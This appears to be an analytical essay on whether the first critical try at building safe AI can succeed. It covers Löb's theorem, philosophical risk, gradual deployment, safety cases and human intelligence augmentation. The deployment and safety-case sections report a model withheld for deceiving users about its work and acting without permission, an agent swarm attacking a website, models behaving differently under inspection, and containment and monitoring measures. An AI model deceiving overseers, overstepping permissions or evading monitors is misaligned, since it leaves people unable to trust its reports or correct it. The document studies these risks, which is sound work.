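A self-improving AI that relied on proofs would also have to approve successors cleverer than itself. It could not check each of their future decisions, because if it could, it wouldn't need them, so it would have to trust their reasoning in general.

The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a logical theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and let it include ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can already prove *S* itself. The proof goes roughly like this:

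1. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true". Use a trick of Kurt Gödel's to construct a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true".
2. Now reason within *T*. Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, since checking a finished proof is a mechanical task.
3. Putting these together, *T* proves *S*. By the assumption in step 1, *S* is true.
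4. This reasoning has shown that if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true. But that sentence is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. *T* can therefore prove that it proves *L*, and *S* follows.

A theory that could prove its own soundness would be useless. Such a theory could prove, for every sentence *S*, that if it proves *S*, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

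Suppose an AI acts only when *T* proves that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the AI needs to know that any action *T* proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can establish this only for actions that *T* can already prove safe, so the AI would have to check the actions individually. Taken literally, the same problem would stop the AI from trusting its future self.

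Giving the first AI a stronger theory, *T* plus the assumption that *T* is sound, only delays the problem. That AI can approve a successor that uses *T*, but the successor can approve only a machine with a theory weaker than *T*, and so on. If the builders stack 100 such assumptions on top of *T*, they get about 100 generations before the AI can no longer approve anything as strong as *T*. An AI that needs to make a million changes would soon run out of assumptions.

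Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent is one whose decision process approves building very similar agents, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle, including an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove the next one sound. They also extended the results to environments the agent only partly knows, as long as nothing in them happens by chance. They had only a very crude version for agents that reason with probabilities, as any real AI must, and they left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself.

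*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, made more progress on uncertainty. It presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and improves its probabilities as it computes for longer. The probabilities act like prices in a betting market, set so that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited money. The paper proves that the algorithm eventually learns to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it expects to assign a statement 90% probability later, it doesn't now expect that probability to be too high. This doesn't run into Löb's theorem because the algorithm never claims to prove that its later beliefs will be true.

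This was an advance on a problem that might have had no solution. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also concerns beliefs, whereas a self-improving AI needs to keep the same aims.

Löb's theorem doesn't show that self-improving AI must be unsafe, or that people can't trust one. Mathematicians trust arithmetic although it can't prove itself sound, and they can prove it sound in set theory, which is stronger. Human researchers could likewise use a stronger theory to check the first successor, but they would need some other basis for trusting a long series of successors that each approve the next. Present AI systems raise a more basic problem, because they are neural networks whose aims nobody has managed to write down as a statement that a formal theory could prove.

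### Philosophy's poor record

Carl Shulman of MIRI expected a good Friendly AI team to avoid launching something unsafe by mistake by adopting very high standards of proof, knowing its own limits and biases, and abandoning any design it couldn't show to be safe. Dai replied in 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, that no team could meet those standards, because any Friendly AI design includes philosophical assumptions and philosophers have fully solved virtually none of their important problems. Many of those assumptions might also become permanent once the AI was in charge. Dai asked why a team should aim for a standard it could already foresee it would never reach.

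Dai was taking an "outside view", which means predicting how a project will go from how similar projects went, ignoring how promising it looks from within. Yudkowsky had himself recommended the outside view for problems that resemble each other, where people are habitually too optimistic and unexpected trouble is common. Dai thought philosophy fit that description.

One reader objected that philosophy's record looks so bad because solved problems leave the subject, as questions about matter and motion did when they moved to physics. Another participant replied by quoting the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, which covered thirty important questions. Those who took a side typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers granted that physicists also disagree about the big questions of the moment, but he predicted much less agreement among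 philosophers than among scientists on the big questions their fields faced in past centuries.

Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy were mostly ones where people could check an answer by proof or experiment, and he didn't think the problems in designing a Friendly AI were like that. This is a good answer if he is right about Friendly AI, but as the first reader pointed out, people can't always tell in advance which problems will be easy. Before anyone studied the brain, for example, people might reasonably have expected the mind to be impossible to investigate.

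Yudkowsky disagreed with Dai about how hard the problems are. He thought the true answers to "hard" philosophical questions would fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai pointed out that a short answer can be hard to find. Whether P equals NP, for example, is a yes-or-no question that mathematicians still haven't answered. A mathematician who solves it will at least have a proof, but Dai didn't think anyone knew how to justify a philosophical answer that way. The best people can do is look for holes in an idea for a long time and slowly gain confidence as they fail to find any.

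Yudkowsky also denied that he could infer much about his own chances from other philosophers' failures. He said they thought so differently from him that they seemed like "entirely different sorts of creatures". The one exception he mentioned was Gary Drescher, who had independently solved free will in the same way. Yudkowsky said he would be worried if Drescher had then spent decades failing at another of Yudkowsky's problems.

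Dai feared that Yudkowsky would solve philosophical problems "incorrectly while thinking" he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky had often claimed to have solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, but Dai read the solution and was completely dissatisfied. The inventors of utilitarianism and of the standard theory of rational choice had also missed problems that others found later. Dai's argument is stronger, because someone who uses new methods may not share the old methods' record of failure but has no record of success either.

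### Designs that put the questions off

Paul Christiano, who also replied to Dai, doubted that a team would have to solve these problems first. He thought it could build machines that pursue whatever people would have chosen if they had thought for longer, or machines that leave their owners in control and able to make further choices. People could work on ethics and the other problems afterwards. He asked Dai to name one hard philosophical problem that a team would have to solve before building a human-level AI. Dai said he couldn't give a single example because it depended on the design, but he expected each design to involve hard problems.

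Suppose a design requires correct answers to ten philosophical questions, and the team has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35%. For a design that needs only two of those answers, the chance of getting both right is 81%. At 70% per question, those chances fall to about 3% and 49%. Some mistakes might do little harm, but a team should clearly prefer to settle as few questions as possible and put off the rest.

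Dai asked what "thought longer" and "remain in control" would mean. An AI inevitably affects which options people have and what they choose. A very persuasive adviser could get you to accept either of two plans by changing how it describes them. You would make every decision, but it would be hard to call that control. Christiano replied that you don't have to define something formally to achieve it. That is true of many things, such as health, which doctors restore without an exact definition. But doctors can see whether a patient is getting better, while someone influenced by such an adviser may not be able to see that anything is wrong.

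Christiano also argued more generally that there are usually many ways to do something, so without a strong reason you shouldn't expect all of them to require the same impossible step. He complained that Dai and Yudkowsky were both very confident, based on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples, that most people would fail. This seems fair. Philosophy's record is a good reason to distrust a team that claims to have settled ethics, but a weaker reason to distrust one that has deliberately left ethics open.

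Wei Dai later worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. If people learn to trust philosophical ideas by trying and failing to find flaws in them, new ideas will tend to look better than they are.

A later commenter asked whether a Friendly AI with some philosophical mistakes would be worse than an unsafe one, or than extinction. Dai's argument was about whether a team could meet very high standards of proof, but if a Friendly AI only has to be better than those alternatives, the team may not need to meet those standards.

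### Learning from weaker systems

AI companies have mostly hoped to gain confidence from experience. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out a plan to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, partly to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, even the first critical try will be a small step from something people have already studied.

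If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing any, you can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. AI developers can run that many. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of the situations that matter, and nobody can sample situations in which the AI is powerful enough that people can't stop it.

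To estimate whether safety methods will work at the critical step, researchers have to rely on the record of earlier steps. Suppose that their methods have carried over from one generation to the next 20 times in a row. By a rough rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of failure next time is one in 22, or 4.5%. That risk might be acceptable if waiting were very dangerous, but it is far higher than one in a thousand. To justify more confidence, researchers would have to understand why the methods worked and show that those reasons would still hold. They would also have to show that the critical step wasn't unusual in some other way.

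The actual record is mixed rather than a run of 20 successes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model that could work on a problem for a long time, they saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that this showed the value of gradual deployment, which did catch what the tests had missed. But it also showed that a model could pass all of OpenAI's tests and still have serious faults, which would have been far worse if the model had been too powerful to switch off.

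Tests worked better for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would press on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on the results, but they are discouraging for anyone who hopes to extrapolate from one generation of models to the next, because the newer model was less well aligned.

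Learning from failures also becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the site that featured in Anthropic's simulated attack. David Robinson, who helped to draft OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities and has since left, thinks releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear is no longer enough. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Those industries are good models of carefulness, but they became safe partly by investigating accidents, and AI developers may not get the chance to do that if the first critical try fails.

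### Safety cases

AI developers have started to write safety cases, as nuclear and aviation companies do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state its claims, its evidence and how the evidence supports the claims, so that other people can look for the weak point. A safety case is an attempt to write down in full the *A* in Ord and colleagues' formula.

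The easiest safety case to make is that a system is too weak to do serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once considered this argument sufficient to address the risk of irreversible loss of control from the models of the time, and began planning safety cases for more capable ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also committed to making safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reviewed the field and found mostly sketches and prototypes, and that experts disagreed about how much good safety cases would do.

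Developers had usually concentrated on whether to release a finished model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that the company was writing safety cases before runs it expected to make a model significantly more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

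The three technical parts of OpenAI's cases are alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, developers should remove tasks that a model can cheat at, so that they don't reward cheating, and track whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning. Otherwise training might teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less informative to monitors. Containment means keeping the model inside a secure environment. Monitoring should catch misbehaviour quickly, and a run should stop automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

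A Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail about who checks the case. Someone outside the team that wrote it has to write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

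These are sensible ways to make a bad argument less likely to be accepted. A dissenter would have been useful at the collider, where an error went unnoticed for five years. These measures also add expense and delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones. But the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model, and may share its assumptions.

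In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them into doing so, that they haven't tried it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

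Even if Apollo confirms all four claims, those about tests and internal use cover only models that people can stop. The claim about reasoning holds only while a model's reasoning is in a form that people or their monitors can follow. The claim about incentives would be the most useful in a critical try, because it concerns why a model behaves well, not just whether it has so far. It is probably also the hardest to establish, since it requires knowing what goals a very large amount of training has given the model.

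OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft manufacturer can use decades of data on how metal cracks. Unlike metal, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

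In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on keeping models away from the live internet. Teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find gaps first. This may well make a training run acceptably safe, but it doesn't show that a model would be safe to let out, and containment won't protect people from a model that can defeat it. A safety case for the first critical try would have to rest almost entirely on alignment, the safeguard that OpenAI trusts least.

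OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would be raised as safety methods improve "and as human capabilities grow". Under such a rule, making people smarter would be one way to raise the limits on AI.

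## Whether smarter people would favour safe AI over unsafe AI

OpenAI's proposal treats human ability as a safeguard, because more capable people could be trusted with more capable AI. But those people could also build unsafe AI sooner. Augmentation would speed up nearly all research, so its effect on safety depends on which research it speeds up most.

Benson-Tilsen, who works on augmentation, wrote a post explaining why he expects it to make an AI catastrophe less likely. In a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why it might make one more likely. He doesn't believe all of them, but some made him hesitate.

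A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, helps to show where the two posts differ. Smarter people would do some parts of a project faster, such as finding new ideas, but not others, such as waiting for equipment or for an election. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on the parts they would speed up, and let *k* be how many times faster they would do them. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

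If *p* is 50%, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however clever the people are.

As a hypothetical example, alignment would take another 60 years at the present pace and unsafe AI would take 40. Augmented people then arrive and do the parts that depend on ideas four times as fast:

| Share of the work that augmentation speeds up | Alignment solved in | Unsafe AI built in |
|---|---|---|
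| 90% of alignment, 50% of AI building | 19.5 years | 25 years |
| 80% of both | 24 years | 16 years |
| 50% of alignment, 80% of AI building | 37.5 years | 16 years |

Helping alignment and AI building equally isn't enough. In the middle row, alignment still loses the race, and the catastrophe comes 24 years sooner. The sequel also argues that equal help isn't enough, and adds that a Friendly AI would itself probably need most of the advances that make an unsafe one possible. In this example, alignment has to gain at least 1.5 times as much as AI building, and more if augmentation comes late. If the augmented people arrived after 20 years, alignment would narrowly lose even in the top row, taking 33 years against 32.5 for unsafe AI.

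### Reasons to expect safety to gain more

Benson-Tilsen expects something like the top row. He thinks good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones, as in his comparison with surgery, especially with only one try. He thinks the same is true of governments and social norms. A country has only one government, which changes slowly, so people can't try dozens of constitutions to see which works best over a century.

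Bostrom, quoted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*, thinks smarter people would make progress more by insight and less by trial and error. Muehlhauser agreed in 2013 that augmentation might make designers' understanding matter more in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge, but he doubted the effect would be big enough to change the outcome.

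Benson-Tilsen also thinks augmentation would weaken the motive for building AI. AI developers promise cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. If millions of geniuses were already providing these, fewer people would want to gamble on AI, and companies would find it harder to defend the gamble in public. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument. Benson-Tilsen adds that a richer society could spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. He also suspects that some clever children end up building AI because they were treated badly at school or had too few friends like themselves, though he admits this is speculative.

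Abundance would probably weaken the public case for building AI more than the private motives for building it. Even if cancer were cured, people would still want profit and fear being overtaken, and some of the richest countries in history are now racing to build AI.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that smarter people might see the danger for themselves. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and a leader who better understood what they were building might stop. He concedes that very clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. For example, you would recoil if someone tried to draw your blood with a needle they had just used on a patient with HIV, because you understand infection well enough for an invisible virus to feel real. He also expects AI researchers to lose confidence if many people who were obviously more able and knew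 more about AI almost unanimously told them to stop.

A commenter on the sequel saw little sign of this among people who are already very able. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure he later lowered to several million, and said that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, though they could no longer claim not to have heard of it. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. Benson-Tilsen replied that such competence probably takes high intelligence together with other rare traits. More intelligence would then greatly help people who have those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them.

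### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers a three-line "proof", which he says isn't really a proof, that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk from AI. His premises are that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one.

This applies a test that Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed in *The Reversal Test* for debates about enhancement. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present value is better than the values on both sides of it. If they can't, they may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

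People do seem to have this bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

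Bostrom and Ord asked whether enhancement would be good overall. Benson-Tilsen asks only about AI, and the first line of his proof is doubtful for that narrower question. If everyone became too unintelligent to build powerful AI, the risk from AI would disappear. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* observed that people stuck with Roman technology would never have to worry about unsafe AI, though he didn't think this made their situation good. Someone can therefore consistently believe that less intelligence would reduce the risk from AI and more would increase it. They aren't claiming that the present level is best, so the test puts no burden on them.

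Bostrom and Ord also note that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, and eventually much larger ones. A later critique, *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognised.

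The sequel replies directly to the test that laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people of present ability, and that a sudden change might damage whatever capacity they have to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord would call this a transition cost, and they use a thought experiment to weigh such costs. A poison in the water supply makes everybody slightly less intelligent, and gene therapy exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison starts to clear, so people are about to become more intelligent than ever. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, so it seems odd to refuse the same gain when it comes from enhancement.

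That is a good answer to worries about school curricula, which teachers can rewrite, but it is less reassuring about AI because a catastrophe during the transition would be permanent.

### "Red" and "Blue" research

Benson-Tilsen's sequel divides research on making AI more capable into two rough kinds. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, using bigger training runs and more money. "Blue" research looks for new ideas about how to build a mind. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while Blue research does more to bring powerful AI closer in the long run.

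Governments could control Red research more easily than Blue research, because Red research needs large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Blue research may need only an ordinary computer and people to talk to, and inspectors would struggle even to define what they were looking for.

Augmentation would directly speed up Blue research more than Red research, since finding hard ideas is most of the work in Blue research. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that very intelligent people are drawn to ambitious technical puzzles that they can work on alone. This is a problem for the augmentation-first strategy, which relies on a halt to allow time for augmentation. If governments enforce the halt by watching data centres, they will stop Red research but miss most Blue research. Augmented people might then find ways to build powerful AI with so little computing power that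 watching data centres no longer worked.

Augmentation would also help red research in other ways. AI companies offer high pay and status, and they could recruit augmented people more aggressively than anyone else. Talented people have kept joining them despite years of public warnings about the danger, so augmented children who grow up hearing the same warnings may well join too. Companies might also hurry to finish before augmented rivals overtook them or persuaded governments to stop them. A country that lacked augmentation might race to build AI for the same reason.

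Regulation would probably gain much less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, so their work is mostly repetition. Politicians have other crises, the public needs time to take in alarming news, and most people already alive would not be augmented. If augmentation made only 20% of this work four times as fast, the whole would speed up by less than a fifth. Benson-Tilsen fears that researchers could eventually outrun regulators, much as film pirates have. A public fight over augmentation could also distract governments from AI.

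These arguments are strongest if augmentation makes people better at technical work and little else. Earlier in the dispute, some people argued that smarter humans would also design better treaties. A well-designed inspection system might make up for slow politics, though politicians would still have to adopt it.

### Whether alignment can use the extra ability

A more serious worry in the sequel is that clever people might contribute less to alignment than to building AI. AI builders can try many ideas and quickly see which ones work. They can often combine a new training method with existing designs, which suggests further experiments, and faster chips or discoveries about the brain can help too. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in systems that don't exist yet, so alignment researchers learn less from experiments.

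Alignment ideas also tend to show what won't work. He compares this with the P versus NP problem, where mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods can't produce an answer. A newcomer who doesn't know those results will probably waste years on a method they rule out. Alignment researchers likewise have to learn each known obstacle before they can search in the right place, which makes the work harder to divide among many people.

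He concludes that alignment might benefit mainly from a few extremely able people, while AI development would also benefit from many moderately able ones. If so, a programme that made millions of people slightly smarter could be worse for safety than one that produced a few hundred people smarter than anyone now alive.

This describes only part of alignment. As Chen and colleagues' experiments showed, researchers can already work on some well-defined faults in parallel and measure their progress. Alignment is also a small field, so it could gain more in percentage terms even if most augmented people went elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that there are 500 alignment researchers and 20,000 people making AI more capable. If 50 augmented people join the first group and 500 join the second, the first grows by 10% and the second by 2.5%. But if the main obstacle is a series of difficult ideas that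 people must find in order, 10% more researchers may make little difference.

### Faster growth

Muehlhauser preferred slower economic growth, and augmentation would probably spread widely and speed growth up. This was one of his two main reasons for doubting augmentation.

Yudkowsky argued for slower growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He expected Friendly AI to depend on a long chain of mathematical insights, whereas people could build unsafe AI by combining many separate pieces and adding computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and computers, which help unsafe AI more than Friendly AI. He said he would rather live in a world with a deadline of 2055 than one of 2035. A comment on *Existential risk and economic growth* attributes a simpler version of the argument to Dai: safe AI is harder to build and currently gets less effort, so slower growth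 leaves more time to correct this.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backwards. Unless the population also grows, economic growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. For example, someone with a self-driving car can think about research instead of traffic. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done separately, which should help work that is hard to divide.

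Grace's reply is more convincing about augmentation than about growth. A self-driving car saves an hour a day, but an augmented researcher might follow a single chain of ideas much further before retiring, so it is hard to treat augmentation as just another source of growth. But augmented people working on Blue research would benefit in the same way.

Other readers doubted that growth mattered much in either direction. One pointed out that research is such a small part of the economy that the cause of a slowdown could matter more than the slowdown itself. For example, a cold war between the United States and China might reduce growth while speeding up military technology. Another feared that a stagnant economy would make people more "bitter and cutthroat", which would be a bad setting for building AI. Because growth has so many conflicting effects, it is a weak reason to oppose augmentation.

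### Intelligence and good judgement

Muehlhauser's other concern, which is harder to dismiss, was that rationality and philosophical skill might not keep improving with IQ above about 140. He knew too many people with high IQs who would have been happy with an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that is highest for random noise. But he also suggested that atheism increases with IQ above that level, which he took as a good sign. Readers objected that the study he linked to compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones and didn't measure IQ.

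*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many common biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. One was the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already spent a lot on it. Ability did help with some other tasks. In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to judge an argument by whether they believed its conclusion.

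According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Someone who saw both versions might notice the inconsistency. Real decisions usually come in one version, with nothing to warn people of a bias.

The most worrying result for AI safety concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in ways that favour what you already believe. A team needs to avoid this bias when deciding whether its own AI is safe. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* reports that the size of the bias is only very weakly related to intelligence. In one very large group of university students, Stanovich and his colleagues found the bias on 15 policy questions, and students of higher cognitive ability were no less biased on any of them than students of lower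 ability.

More able people may not notice their own biases either. West, Stanovich and a colleague studied 482 people's tendency to see biases in others but not in themselves. For six of the seven biases, people with higher ability showed this tendency slightly more. A later study by other researchers found no such pattern for verbal test scores, and found the tendency slightly weaker in people with higher mathematics scores.

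Intelligence and rationality are still related. The cognitive reflection test asks questions with an obvious but wrong answer, so people do well only if they stop to check. Scores on it correlate at 0.44 with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Squaring that figure suggests that SAT scores account for about 19% of the variation in reflection test scores, which is substantial but leaves plenty to other things, such as willingness to doubt your first answer. Many of Stanovich's participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the whole population does. This tends to make correlations look weaker than they are.

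Intelligence may also help people learn to think better. One of Muehlhauser's readers argued that a pill adding 50 IQ points wouldn't by itself make anyone rational, but that people who had taken it would do better in a course on rational thinking. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, hoped to find out how much such courses could improve people's thinking, though Muehlhauser thought it would have to grow a lot first. If such courses work, augmentation and training would be worth much more together than separately.

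### High ability and achievement

Evidence about careers is more favourable to augmentation. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, identified American children who did exceptionally well on the SAT by age 13 and followed them for decades. The top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, so the study can show whether differences in ability above that level still matter.

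Differences in ability do seem to matter, even within the top 1%. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants in the top 1%, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. Those with higher childhood scores went on to produce more creative work. The next year the same researchers found that, among 1,586 participants, higher scorers were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among those with the same level of degree. In another group, 320 children who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 went on to pursue doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate.

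These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence stops being useful at about 140. They don't show that augmentation would have the same effect, since children with high scores may also have had better schools or more ambitious parents. The 2007 study also found that people whose mathematics scores were high relative to their verbal scores tended towards science and patents, while those with the opposite pattern tended towards the humanities and writing. An augmentation method that mainly raised mathematical ability might therefore produce more AI builders than philosophers.

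Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that augmentation could help people achieve more without making them much better at doubting themselves. The sequel compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The strength alone would be disastrous, but it need not do much harm if the child also gains an adult's self-control.

However, neither kind of evidence measures the ability that matters most on the first critical try, which is being right about a problem that gives no feedback until it is too late. Tests for bias take minutes and have answers the experimenter already knows. Scientists earn patents and publications in fields where examiners, reviewers and further experiments reveal at least some of their mistakes. Nobody has measured whether exceptional ability helps people when they get no such feedback.

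### Who gets the augmentation

Benson-Tilsen assumes throughout the sequel that augmentation would be open to anyone who wanted it. He thinks restricting it to people with good intentions would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. He also sees open access as the stricter test, because a method that improves safety when everyone can use it should do at least as well if only well-intentioned people could.

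In the least favourable row of the earlier table, alignment took 37.5 years and unsafe AI took 16. If the programme augmented only alignment researchers, unsafe AI would still take 40 years, so alignment would finish first. But if leaks made AI building just 7% faster, unsafe AI would again finish first. Members of a small augmented group might also share the same mistakes and trust each other's judgement too much to catch them.

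Muehlhauser thought in 2013 that this plan would be very hard to carry out because the technology would have to be kept secret. He could imagine one exception, a technique that made people much smarter but also gave them a 10% chance of cancer. A few altruists working on Friendly AI might accept that risk while most AI researchers refused. The plan might then work without secrecy, but only if the treatment happened to have a side effect that deterred most AI researchers but not the altruists, which is unlikely.

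Another argument is that open access to augmentation is safer. Benson-Tilsen points out that societies normally rely on a majority to restrain the few who behave dangerously. An augmented minority may escape that restraint, but if everybody can have augmentation, the majority gains ability too. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* went further and proposed free cognitive enhancement for people who also accept some form of moral enhancement, though he admitted that it was hard to say who should define moral improvement.

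Whether anyone can restrict augmentation to a safety team depends heavily on the method. A team could give a drug or a brain implant to its existing members, whose work and opinions it knows. Embryo selection produces children who will choose their own careers some twenty years later. Benson-Tilsen considers genetic methods of this kind the most likely to succeed. Parents already use the same technology to reduce the risk of disease, so it would be hard to justify keeping it from the public. Advocates of genetic methods should therefore plan on open access, and some of the people they help to create will probably build AI.

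## How far human intelligence can be raised

Benson-Tilsen wants augmentation to produce many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. *If Anyone Builds It* calls for researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" and treats this as a modest improvement. The distance between these targets is hard to judge because IQ measures a person's rank, not an amount of ability.

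To make an IQ test, psychologists give it to a few thousand people and set the scale so that someone who does better than 84% of them scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130. Among 2,000 people, only two or three will score above 145, so psychologists have almost nobody to compare with more able test-takers, and most tests stop at about 160. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever lived. Probably none of them had an IQ of 205, and no existing test could identify someone who did. Benson-Tilsen accepts that IQ is a very imperfect stand-in for problem-solving ability but thinks it is good enough for his purpose. That's reasonable in the range where people with higher scores do achieve more, but nobody knows what a person with an IQ of 205 could do.

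"One or two steps beyond Einstein" is even vaguer. Einstein never took a modern IQ test, but if he was one in a billion, his IQ would have been about 190. If a step is a standard deviation, one step beyond him is 205, the same as Benson-Tilsen's target. A step could also be the usual gap between the most able person in a billion and the runner-up, which is only about two points. In that case, a method that added five points would be enough, as long as it worked on the most able people alive.

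### Small gains and rare people

A small rise in average IQ would make very able people much more common, because a bell curve thins out faster the further you go from the middle. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, there would be about 17 times as many people above 145. The multiplier is bigger at higher levels:

| IQ above | People today | After a 15-point rise | Times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
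| 145 | 11 million | 180 million | 17 |
| 160 | 250,000 | 11 million | 43 |
| 190 | 8 | 2,300 | 290 |
| 205 | 0.01 | 8 | 770 |

These figures assume that the scores of eight billion people follow a bell curve exactly, which nobody can check for the last two rows.

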